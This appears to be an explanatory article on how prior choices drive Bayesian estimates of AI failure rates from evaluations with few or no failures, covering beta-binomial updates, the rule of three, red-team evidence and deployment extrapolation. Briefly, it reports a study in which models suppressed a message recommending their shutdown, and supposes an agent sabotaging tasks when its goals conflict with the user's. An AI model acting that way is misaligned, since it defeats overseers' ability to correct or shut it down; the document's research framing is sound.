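# How prior assumptions drive Bayesian risk estimates made from AI evaluations

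## How evaluation results become a risk estimate

Bayesian risk estimation for AI uses test results to estimate a system's probability of failure, its level of capability or the expected amount of harm. It combines the results with a prior, the probability distribution that an analyst gives to the unknown quantity before using the results. If the tests record many failures, analysts who start from different priors usually reach similar estimates. But tests for dangerous behaviour may record very few failures, or none, and then the choice of prior can determine the estimate. Prior sensitivity analysis is a group of methods for measuring how much each assumption in a prior affects the conclusion.

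Researchers build statistical models because a test score alone does not measure risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability evaluations show whether a system can do something, but not how probable or severe the resulting harm would be. Estimating that harm from a score requires further assumptions, and a model at least lets others inspect them.

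### A thousand tests without a failure

An evaluator might run an AI agent through 1,000 test episodes, score each one as harmful or not, and find that none is harmful. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The unknown quantity is the failure rate θ, the probability that the agent takes a harmful action in a single episode. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) starts from much the same situation, in which a developer tests a system repeatedly on independent inputs and observes whether each output contains a failure.

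An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 episodes would still complete 1,000 episodes without a failure about 61% of the time. Dividing failures by trials gives 0/1,000 = 0, but this result doesn't show that θ is zero. A Bayesian analysis therefore keeps a distribution over θ. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed results for each value of θ. The product, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior, the distribution of θ given both the prior and the results.

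For 1,000 independent episodes without a failure, the likelihood of a failure rate $\theta$ is $(1-\theta)^{1000}$. It equals 0.90 for a rate of one in 10,000, 0.37 for one in 1,000, and about 0.00004 for one in 100, so the test nearly rules out a rate of one in 100. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes the same process in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), where an explicit model of how the data came about gives the likelihood, and a Bayesian analysis then uses that likelihood to quantify the uncertainty.

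The formula assumes that the episodes are independent and share one failure rate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, defend that assumption for tasks that each begin in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, but say it fails for agentic workflows in which one task affects the next through memory or tool use. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially with agents. If the 1,000 episodes were really 50 scenarios run 20 times each, they would probably carry much less information than the formula assumes, and a better prior would not fix that. The running example assumes that the evaluator reset the agent before every episode and drew the episodes at random from the work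 the agent will do once deployed. It also takes the scorer's definition of harm as given.

### The beta-binomial update

The usual prior for a probability is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It covers the values from 0 to 1, and two positive numbers, a and b, fix its shape. Its density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. The likelihood of k failures in n trials has the same form, so multiplying the two only adds the exponents:

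$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\times\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}=\theta^{a+k-1}(1-\theta)^{b+n-k-1}$$

The right-hand side is another beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior and k failures in n trials therefore give the posterior Beta(a + k, b + n − k), whose mean is

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

Much of the literature counts successes where this example counts failures. That swaps the roles of a and b and changes nothing else.

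Under a uniform prior (a = b = 1), every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand. With k = 0 and n = 1,000, the posterior is Beta(1, 1001) and its mean is 1/1002, or just under 0.1%. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this estimate as a common approach in safety applications and the prior's mean of one half as generally conservative.

The letters a and b are awkward to argue about. Nobody has a strong opinion on whether b should be 1 or 40. It is easier to describe the prior by its mean, m = a/(a + b), and its strength, c = a + b. The posterior mean then becomes a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed failure rate:

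$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}=\frac{c}{c+n}\,m+\frac{n}{c+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}$$

The prior's strength, c, works like a number of imaginary episodes that the analyst saw before the test. The uniform prior has a mean of m = 0.5 and a strength of c = 2, so it counts as two episodes, one of which went wrong.

The numbers that fix the shape of a prior, such as m and c, are called prior hyperparameters, and the analyst has to choose them. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts how often a system will succeed on a benchmark from at most 31 observed outcomes. It sets the prior mean from public records of earlier evaluations, averaged so that each benchmark counts equally, and fixes the prior strength at 2, a value chosen after trying several on development data. Both choices are sensible, but another team could make different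 ones from the same records without being wrong.

### Groups of tasks and chains of events

Real evaluations rarely consist of 1,000 interchangeable episodes. Suppose they cover ten kinds of work, with 100 episodes each. Combining all the episodes might hide one kind of work with a high failure rate, but treating each kind separately leaves only 100 episodes for each estimate. A hierarchical model is a compromise. Each kind of work has its own failure rate, all ten rates come from a shared prior, and the model estimates that prior's centre and spread from all the results at once. Results for one kind of work therefore shift the estimates for the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. The estimate for each kind depends mostly on its own results if it has many episodes, and heavily on the other kinds' results if it has few.

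Hierarchical Bayesian models, which pool information across tasks, appeal to AI evaluators partly because results can be expensive to collect. In *HiBayES*, a modelling framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note that solving a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars, so evaluators often have fewer than 20 results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared novices using a language model with novices using only the internet, used this kind of model to pool information across five tasks. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* provides some evidence that the approach helps. It compares four ways of computing uncertainty and finds that hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates on an agentic benchmark.

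Partial pooling adds a layer to the prior. The ten failure rates are unknown, as are the centre and spread of the distribution they come from, so the model estimates a posterior for all of them. The prior hyperparameters are the fixed numbers that define the priors on that centre and spread. In the first worked example from Luettgau and colleagues, they include the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 in the normal prior on overall performance, measured in log-odds, and the scales of 0.5 and 0.1 in the half-normal priors on two quantities that govern spread. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues instead use "hyperparameters" for the centre and strength of the shared prior, and call the fixed numbers above them "hyper-hyper-parameters".

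A Bayesian network extends the calculation from behaviour to consequences. It is a diagram of variables, called nodes, in which an arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the state of the first. The analyst assigns a prior to each node with no incoming arrow, and assigns every other node probabilities conditional on the nodes that point to it. The rules of probability then determine how new evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to set measurable limits on AI-enabled cyber risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds networks that link an AI system's benchmark scores to the probability of a successful attack, and that probability to expected annual losses.

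A short chain of calculations with invented figures shows how the failure rate affects the risk estimate. Suppose the agent will run 100,000 episodes a year, a monitoring system misses 10% of harmful actions whatever the failure rate, and each missed action costs $50,000. With the uniform prior, the expected number of harmful actions is 100,000/1002, or about 100. The monitor misses about ten of them, so the expected annual loss is about $499,000. This loss is proportional to the mean failure rate, so a prior that doubled the mean would double the loss. A full network has more nodes, and data will not be available for all of them. Where data are scarce, the cyber-thresholds proposal is to weight an expert's estimate by the expert's confidence and treat that weight as the size of a hypothetical dataset. The weight then plays the same role at that node as the strength c.

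### Draws from the posterior

The beta-binomial model is unusual because its answer has a short, exact formula. With ten group rates and a shared prior, rescaling the product of prior and likelihood requires integrals that generally have no simple formula. *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* (2018) notes that hierarchical models are rarely evaluated directly. The alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

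MCMC produces a long list of values instead of a formula for the posterior. In its simplest version, the algorithm starts at some combination of values for the unknown quantities, generates a nearby candidate, and scores both points by multiplying prior by likelihood. The chain always moves to a candidate with a higher score, and moves to one with a lower score with probability equal to the candidate's score divided by the current one. The rescaling constant, which is hard to compute, is the same at both points, so it cancels. Over a long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability, so its successive positions can serve as draws from the posterior.

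Luettgau and colleagues use a related but more efficient algorithm. They run four chains in parallel, discard 2,000 warm-up draws, keep the next 2,000 to 4,000 and check that the chains agree. The average of the draws for θ estimates its posterior mean, and the share of draws above one in 1,000 estimates the probability that the failure rate exceeds one in 1,000.

### From the prior to the conclusion

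Decision-makers usually want one number from the posterior as the output, but the same posterior can supply many. From Beta(1, 1001), the mean failure rate is 0.1%, the probability that the rate exceeds one in 1,000 is 37%, and the probability of at least one harmful action in the next 1,000 episodes is almost exactly 50%. Other applications need different outputs. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing new versions of an agent, applies the beta-binomial update to the old and new pass rates and computes the probability that the new rate is lower by more than a set margin.

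Prior sensitivity analysis studies one function: prior hyperparameters go in, the output comes out, and the data stay fixed. Darges, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2023), in *Variance-based sensitivity of Bayesian inverse problems to the prior distribution*, write it as F(ξ), where ξ is the list of hyperparameters. They developed the idea for models governed by differential equations, such as models of epidemics, but nothing in the definition depends on that. In the running example, with the mean failure rate as output, the function is

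$$F(m,c)=\frac{c\,m}{c+1000}$$

and F(0.5, 2) is the 1/1002 found earlier. With a different output, F is a different function, and it may respond to m and c in a different way.

When a model has no closed formula, computing each value of F requires a new MCMC run under a new prior. Darges and colleagues call this typically infeasible and note that the sampler may need to be retuned for each prior. A study that needed 10,000 values of F, at ten minutes a run, would take one computer about 69 days.

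How much F changes with the prior is separate from ordinary statistical uncertainty. Under the uniform prior, the posterior standard deviation of θ is about 0.1%, as large as the mean, and 95% of the posterior lies below 0.3%. These figures describe the remaining uncertainty about θ if the analyst accepts that prior. They don't show how the result would change under another prior, and Beta(0.5, 0.5), also a standard choice, would have halved the mean. Running the sampler for longer doesn't help, because extra draws reduce only the computational error. Ergun and colleagues state that their uncertainty figures are conditional on the prior mean they fitted and do not fully represent the uncertainty in that mean.

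Critics of Bayesian methods have long complained that the prior is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that an analyst has to state it openly, so other researchers can criticise it. This is a fair defence of using priors, but a reader who sees "Normal(0, 1)" in a methods section still can't tell whether a different prior would change the conclusion. Treating m and c as unknown and giving them a prior doesn't solve this problem, because that prior has hyperparameters too.

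## Why tests with few failures leave the prior in charge

In the running example, where an agent completes 1,000 test episodes without a failure, replacing one defensible prior with another can change the estimated failure rate a hundredfold. The table below gives the posterior mean, in failures per million episodes, under four beta priors for that record and for records with one and five failures. Statisticians often choose Beta(1, 1) or Beta(0.5, 0.5) when they want the prior to add as little information as possible. Beta(0.1, 9.9) and Beta(0.01, 0.99) both have a mean of 1%, which an analyst might take from experience with earlier agents. Beta(0.1, 9.9) counts as ten imaginary episodes and Beta(0.01, 0.99) as one.

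| Prior | No failures | One failure | Five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 998 | 1,996 | 5,988 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 500 | 1,499 | 5,495 |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 99 | 1,089 | 5,050 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 10 | 1,009 | 5,005 |

With no failures, the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest. A single failure cuts the ratio to about two, and five failures cut it to 1.2. None of the four priors counts as more than ten episodes, so the posterior mean, (a + k)/(a + b + n), is close to (a + k)/n. Whether a is 1 or 0.01 therefore hardly matters when k is 5, but when k is 0, a is the entire numerator. After a million episodes without a failure, all four estimates would be far lower, but the highest would still be 100 times the lowest.

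An output like this is prior-dominated, meaning that it changes greatly when one defensible prior replaces another. In the running example, changing the prior from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.01, 0.99) lowers the expected annual loss from about $499,000 to about $5,000, with the same agent, tests and monitor.

Statisticians call estimating a rate from a test with no failures a zero-numerator problem, and doctors faced it long before AI evaluators did. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients. Under a symmetric Beta(a, a) prior, the 95th percentile of the posterior for the new agent's reaction rate falls from 1.8% when a is 1 to arbitrarily close to zero as a approaches 0.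 Winkler and colleagues conclude that such priors are not really noninformative when the count is zero, and that analysts should build a prior from what they know.

That is good advice, but their example shows that it is hard to follow. They start from two judgements, that the mean rate is 0.15% and that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.75%, and fit Beta(0.042, 27.96). After 167 patients without an event, the mean falls to 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's rate. Yet an agent as risky as the old one would have had a 78% chance of producing the same result. The mean falls so steeply because the fitted prior puts about 66% of its probability on rates below one in a million. That is a much stronger claim than either judgement, and an analyst could easily make it without noticing.

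### What a clean record rules out

A thousand episodes without a failure are strong evidence against high failure rates. The probability of such a record, $(1-\theta)^n$, drops to 5% when the failure rate θ is about $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or 3/n. The rule of three uses 3/n as an upper limit on θ, which is 0.3% for 1,000 episodes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval when n is above 30. Drug regulators use it too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody observed in trials. Treating the rule's upper limit as an estimate of the rate causes this error.

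A Bayesian gets the same limit only with certain priors. The 95th percentile of the posterior is 0.30% under Beta(1, 1), 0.19% under Beta(0.5, 0.5), 0.06% under Beta(0.1, 9.9) and 0.0003% under Beta(0.01, 0.99). Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, find that only two of the common noninformative priors agree with the rule of three, and they favour one of those two, the uniform prior. Winkler and colleagues think fixing the beta prior's first parameter, a, at 1 is arbitrary, since one could just as well start from 0.5.

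The agreement shows that the uniform prior is no more optimistic than the standard confidence limit, but the prior may still not describe what anyone believed. Before the test began, Beta(1, 1) gave 1,000 clean episodes a probability of only 1 in 1,001, so a developer who expected the agent to pass held a different prior.

Overestimating a rate is not always cautious. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a metabolic disorder, after the same screening programme had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. If the rule-of-three limit is used as the false-positive rate, the child's probability of having the disorder is 1.8%. With their own prior, Beta(1, 999), it is 5.3%. Overestimating the false-positive rate therefore made the disorder look less likely. Likewise, if a monitor for harmful AI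 actions had never raised a false alarm, overestimating its false-alarm rate would make its first real alarm easier to dismiss.

A clean record of n episodes provides almost no evidence for distinguishing between failure rates far below 1/n. An agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes completes 1,000 clean ones 99% of the time, and an agent that fails once in a million does so 99.9% of the time. The clean record is therefore only 1.009 times as likely under the lower rate. Where the likelihood is this flat, the posterior keeps the shape of the prior. With a Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior, the 1,000 clean episodes raise the probability of a failure rate below one in a million from 87% to 94%. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, they raise it from 0.0001% to 0.1%.

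### From a thousand tests to a million uses

This would matter less if developers deployed a system about as often as they tested it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. So a decision-maker may want to know the probability of at least one failure in N later uses. For a known failure rate it is $1-(1-\theta)^N$. Averaging over the posterior that follows a clean record gives approximately

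$$1-\left(\frac{b+n}{b+n+N}\right)^{a}$$

| Prior | Next use | Next 1,000 uses | Next million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.05% | 29% | 96.8% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.01% | 7% | 50% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.001% | 0.7% | 7% |

For the next use, every prior gives a probability of failure of 0.1% or less, and few decisions would depend on the difference. For the next million uses, a failure is nearly certain under Beta(1, 1) and unlikely under Beta(0.01, 0.99). The odds of failure under those two priors differ by a factor of 100 for one use and about 14,000 for a million uses.

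The gap grows because failure rates that the test could not tell apart give very different chances of failure over a longer deployment. Rates of one in ten million and one in 1,000 are both compatible with 1,000 clean episodes. Over a million uses, the lower rate gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure, while the higher rate makes one nearly certain. The risk estimate therefore depends on how the posterior divides its probability among such rates, which the prior mostly determines. Once N is much larger than n, each further tenfold increase in N multiplies the probability of no failure by 0.1 if a is 1, but by 0.98 if a is 0.01.

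After n trials with no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the underlying failure rate. Tuyl and colleagues correct a common misreading that takes three as a 95% limit on the number of failures in the next n trials. That number varies from run to run even when the underlying rate is fixed. After 1,000 episodes with no failures, a uniform prior gives a 93.75% probability of at most three failures in the next 1,000, and about a 97% probability of at most four. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for counts.

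The number of tests a developer needs also depends on the prior. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of three sensors that missed a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, in a car that brakes if at least two of them detect the pedestrian. Under the uniform prior, the estimated probability that the combined system fails is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 tests in which it stopped every time. Under a Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior, about 900 such tests would be enough.

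Repeating the sensor calculation with a Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior lowers the combined failure probability only about fivefold, because two of the sensors have failures on record. Testing components that sometimes fail therefore reduces the prior's influence, but combining the results this way requires assuming that the sensors fail independently.

Finding failures in testing may reduce the prior's influence only temporarily, because developers usually fix what they find. Suppose the 1,000 episodes contained five failures, all of the same kind, and the developer eliminated that kind without creating new ones. The record then contains no failures of any remaining kind, and the estimate for those is again proportional to a. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* gives an upper bound, without using a prior, on the probability that the next output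 contains a failure unlike any seen so far. The bound remains valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops testing when it is low enough.

### How much evidence a clean record carries

Another way to separate the prior from the test results is to calculate how far the results should shift any prior belief. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs. She compares the hypothesis that the harm rate is elevated with the hypothesis that it is half as high, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results under the elevated rate divided by their probability under the acceptable rate. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Kaur expresses the ratio in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.

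Her main example is a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. For an elevated rate of one harmful output in 1,000, a test with no harmful outputs has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, or 0.375 bits of evidence against the elevated rate. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 44%. One harmful output among the 520 would be 0.625 bits of evidence for it and would raise the probability from 50% to 61%.

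| Elevated harm rate | Clean record | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.78 bits for the acceptable rate | 2.77 bits for the acceptable rate |
| 1 in 200 | 1.88 bits for the acceptable rate | 0.88 bits for the acceptable rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.375 bits for the acceptable rate | 0.625 bits for the elevated rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.038 bits for the acceptable rate | 0.963 bits for the elevated rate |
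| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004 bits for the acceptable rate | 0.996 bits for the elevated rate |

The two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is 1.33 × 10⁻³, or about one in 750. At higher rates the clean record is the stronger evidence, and Kaur uses this to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. She is right that a clean record can be informative, but the comparison is a little odd at the top of the table, where a single harmful output is also reassuring. If the elevated rate is one in 100, the evaluator should expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours the acceptable rate.

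Kaur's figures for rare harms agree with the flat likelihood described above. An evaluator who sees no failures needs 458 prompts to shift the odds by a factor of ten if the elevated rate is one in 100, but 46,049 if it is one in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites she examined has 2,100 prompts.

Deciding whether to deploy a model requires prior odds, even though calculating a likelihood ratio does not. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the prior odds and from how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay unnecessarily. Suppose an evaluator is comparing an elevated failure rate of one in 1,000 with an acceptable rate of one in 2,000, and deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. With even prior odds, the evaluator needs 9,204 clean prompts. With prior odds of ten to one in favour of the acceptable rate, 4,602 are enough.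 The choice of hypotheses also acts as a prior, since it puts all the probability on two rates. If the acceptable rate were practically zero instead of one in 2,000, a clean record would carry about twice as many bits of evidence, though a record of a few hundred prompts would still carry less than one bit.

### When the trials are not independent

All of these calculations treat the trials as independent. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption when modeling tests of automatic emergency braking. Following an international standard, they assume that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. Kaur points out that independence often fails for benchmarks, because many of their prompts are written from a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of trials by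 $1+(m-1)\rho$, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. At an elevated rate of one in 1,000, the clean record then provides about 0.11 bits instead of 0.375, and the rate at which the two results are equally informative rises from one in 750 to about one in 220.

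Suppose that one scenario in twenty makes the agent fail in 10% of episodes and that it never fails in any other scenario, so its average failure rate is 0.5%. If the evaluator draws a new scenario for each of 1,000 episodes, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.7%. If the evaluator instead draws 50 scenarios and runs each 20 times, each scenario has a probability of $0.95+0.05\times0.9^{20}\approx0.956$ of producing no failures, and the chance that all 50 do so is about 11%. Seeing no failures is sixteen times as likely with the second method, so it is much weaker evidence of safety. The standard correction raises the 0.7% to 17%, which is in the right direction but too high. Kaur calls this correction a first-order heuristic and prefers a model that represents the correlation directly.

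Either method needs a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a run with no failures because the data don't show whether failures would have come in clusters. Under Kaur's reporting template, evaluators either estimate the correlation from the run or state an upper bound. After a run with no failures, they can only state a bound, and it has to come from outside the data. ρ is therefore another assumption for the analyst to vary, along with a and b.

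There is good reason to expect failures to cluster. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied unsanctioned behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting down the AI, in 23 language models and 11 simulated environments. The first versions of the tests typically produced no cases, and the researchers had to modify them to get enough cases to study. Across more than 600,000 samples, stated goals, conflicts between the AI's goals and people's, and instructions about independence were among the largest influences on how often models misbehaved. When the researchers pooled models or environments, they kept a separate baseline for each pair of model and environment. The lack of failures in the first versions would have been a poor guide to how models behaved in the modified ones. Conversely, tests that researchers have adjusted until failures appear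 will overstate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

### Getting more from each test

Evaluators can make each test more informative instead of running more tests. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would provide 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed benchmark at an elevated rate of one in 1,000. The success rates are invented, and measuring the 90% would require a model already known to be unsafe. A campaign also counts as only one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the tester chooses each prompt based on the earlier answers.

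Jones and colleagues replace the pass-or-fail score with a probability. A language model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it, and researchers with access to the model's output probabilities can measure how likely it is to give a specific harmful answer. They measured this for each query in an evaluation set and transformed the probabilities. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest values, relating each value to the share of queries that exceed it, and extended the line to forecast how likely the model is to give such an answer to the worst query in a much larger set.

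One test of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the sampled queries, was too low 72% of the time.

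The straight line is an assumption about queries that nobody has run yet. Replacing it with the log-normal curve changes the forecast, much as replacing the prior changes the estimate from a test with no failures. But Jones and colleagues could check their assumption by comparing the forecasts with the outcomes, because they had generated 100,000 queries from each prompt. An evaluator with 1,000 pass-or-fail results and no failures can't make that comparison.

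## Choosing the output, the hyperparameters and their ranges

Even if evaluators can't tell from their results which prior is right, they can compute how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. Before running this analysis, they have to list the priors in the model, choose which output to track and set a range for each hyperparameter. Any prior left off the list stays fixed, so the analysis treats it as certain.

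### Priors under other names

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates AI systems by their time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human professional needs, that a system completes half the time. Its original method fits a curve for each AI,

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t,$$

where p(t) is the probability of completing a task that takes a human time t. Analysts who fit such curves often add a penalty, λβ², to the measure of misfit, so that the slope β doesn't become implausibly large. That penalty is a prior. If β has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and L(β) is the likelihood, then

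$$p(\beta\mid\text{data})\propto L(\beta)\,e^{-\beta^2/2s^2}$$

$$-\log p(\beta\mid\text{data})=-\log L(\beta)+\lambda\beta^2+\text{constant},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{2s^2}$$

The posterior under that normal prior therefore peaks at the slope with the smallest penalised misfit. Darges and colleagues use the same identity to find the posterior's peak by optimisation, without MCMC. Statisticians call such penalties regularisation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in one such penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

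The strength of the prior depends on both λ and whether the program sums or averages the misfit over runs. With λ = 0.5, the prior standard deviation is 1 if the program sums the misfit, but 0.03 if it averages the misfit over 1,000 runs.

Forcing several quantities to be equal is also a prior. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, using a baseline model that gives every AI the same slope. This amounts to a prior that the slopes cannot differ. Fitting each slope separately amounts to a flat prior on the differences, and a normal prior with an adjustable standard deviation covers the cases in between. The shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures, so it is a defensible choice, but it should still be listed among the prior assumptions.

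Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which implies that an AI can move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The straight line is part of the likelihood, so an analyst who varied only the priors would have missed this.

Default priors in software are easy to overlook. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) proposes a default under which changes of 10 in log-odds are improbable, since a change of 5 already moves a probability from 0.01 to 0.5. This default is sensible for most regressions, but it would make a shift of 11.5 improbable, which is the shift in an agent that sabotages one task in 100,000 normally and one in two when its goals conflict with the user's. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues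 (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, describe a package that computes the scale of its default priors from the data, and suggest thinking of that scale as a hyperparameter. A prior strength that the analyst fixes in advance, such as the value of 2 that Ergun and colleagues used, also belongs on the list of hyperparameters.

The weights used to combine experts' priors also affect the risk estimate. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each step of a harmful scenario, fit a distribution to each answer, and combine experts and steps by random sampling. Suppose one expert's prior mean for the failure rate is 1% and another's is 0.01%. Mixing their priors equally gives a mean of about 0.5%, while giving the second expert 90% of the weight gives 0.11%. Taking the geometric mean of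 the two prior means instead would give 0.1%.

A prior may also include a lump of probability on a single value. Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions*, ask experts for the probability that a treatment has no effect. The equivalent for an AI agent is the probability that it never takes the harmful action. If an analyst puts 10% on a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly, 1,000 episodes without a failure raise the 10% to 99.1%. The mean failure rate is then about 9 per million, compared with 998 per million under the uniform prior alone.

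### The output that the decision uses

The same change of prior moves some outputs much more than others. For the running example's 1,000 clean episodes, the four beta priors give these results, with rates per million episodes:

| Prior | Mean | Standard deviation | 95th percentile | Probability that the rate exceeds one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 998 | 997 | 2,990 | 37% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 500 | 706 | 1,920 | 16% |
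| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 99 | 313 | 580 | 2.4% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 10 | 100 | 3 | 0.2% |

From the first row to the last, the standard deviation falls by a factor of 10, the mean by 100, the probability in the last column by about 170 and the 95th percentile by about 900. An analyst who reported only the sensitivity of the output the software printed could therefore badly misjudge the sensitivity of the output that mattered.

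The posterior mean is the right output if harm grows in proportion to the number of failures, as in the running example's expected annual loss. It is also the probability that the next episode fails. An upper percentile suits a rule that requires a developer to show, with stated confidence, that the rate is below some value. If a regulator or company policy has already set the limit, the probability of exceeding it is a more direct output. Murray and colleagues aim for estimates of this last kind, such as the probability that annual cyber damages exceed a given sum. They also give an example about *expected* annual damage, which is a different output because actual damage would vary from year to year even if every probability in the model were known.

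Posterior variance can help an evaluator decide whether to run more tests, but it is a poor guide to deployment decisions. In the table, the standard deviation is smallest under the most optimistic prior because that prior pushes nearly the whole posterior towards zero.

Darges and colleagues also study the posterior's peak, which is misleading when the evaluation recorded no failures. The density of θ is then highest at zero for all four priors in the table, so the peak doesn't change with the prior. In log-odds, the peak is at the value that corresponds to the posterior mean, and it varies a hundredfold across the priors. The change of scale leaves every probability the same but stretches the axis unevenly, which moves the peak.

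How much the prior affects an exceedance probability depends on the limit. The probability that the failure rate exceeds one in 100 is below 0.005% under all four priors, but with a limit of one in a million it ranges from 6% to 99.9%. Writing down the decision rule in advance also helps. A rule that allows deployment if the probability of exceeding one in 1,000 is below 5% would block the agent under the first two priors in the table and release it under the last two.

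### How far each hyperparameter may move

The quickest convention is to take a nominal value and allow 50% either side. Darges and colleagues do this for an epidemic model, where they estimate the logarithms of four rates. Three of the prior means have a nominal value of −1.5, so each range is 1.5 units wide and covers a factor of about 4.5 in the rate itself. The fourth has a nominal value of −10, so its range is ten units wide and covers a factor of about 22,000. A prior mean of zero would get no range. The convention is acceptable for demonstrating a method, but the widths come from the units and don't reflect what anyone knows about the rates.

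An AI evaluator would face the same problem. A prior mean of 1% becomes a range of 0.5% to 1.5% if the analyst applies the convention to the probability, but 0.1% to 9.1% if they apply it to the log-odds. With the first range and a prior strength between 0.5 and 1.5, the posterior mean after 1,000 clean episodes varies by a factor of nine. Beta(1, 1) lies far outside those ranges, so the analysis would miss the hundredfold difference in the table. The Sobol indices also depend on the ranges and the scale used to set them.

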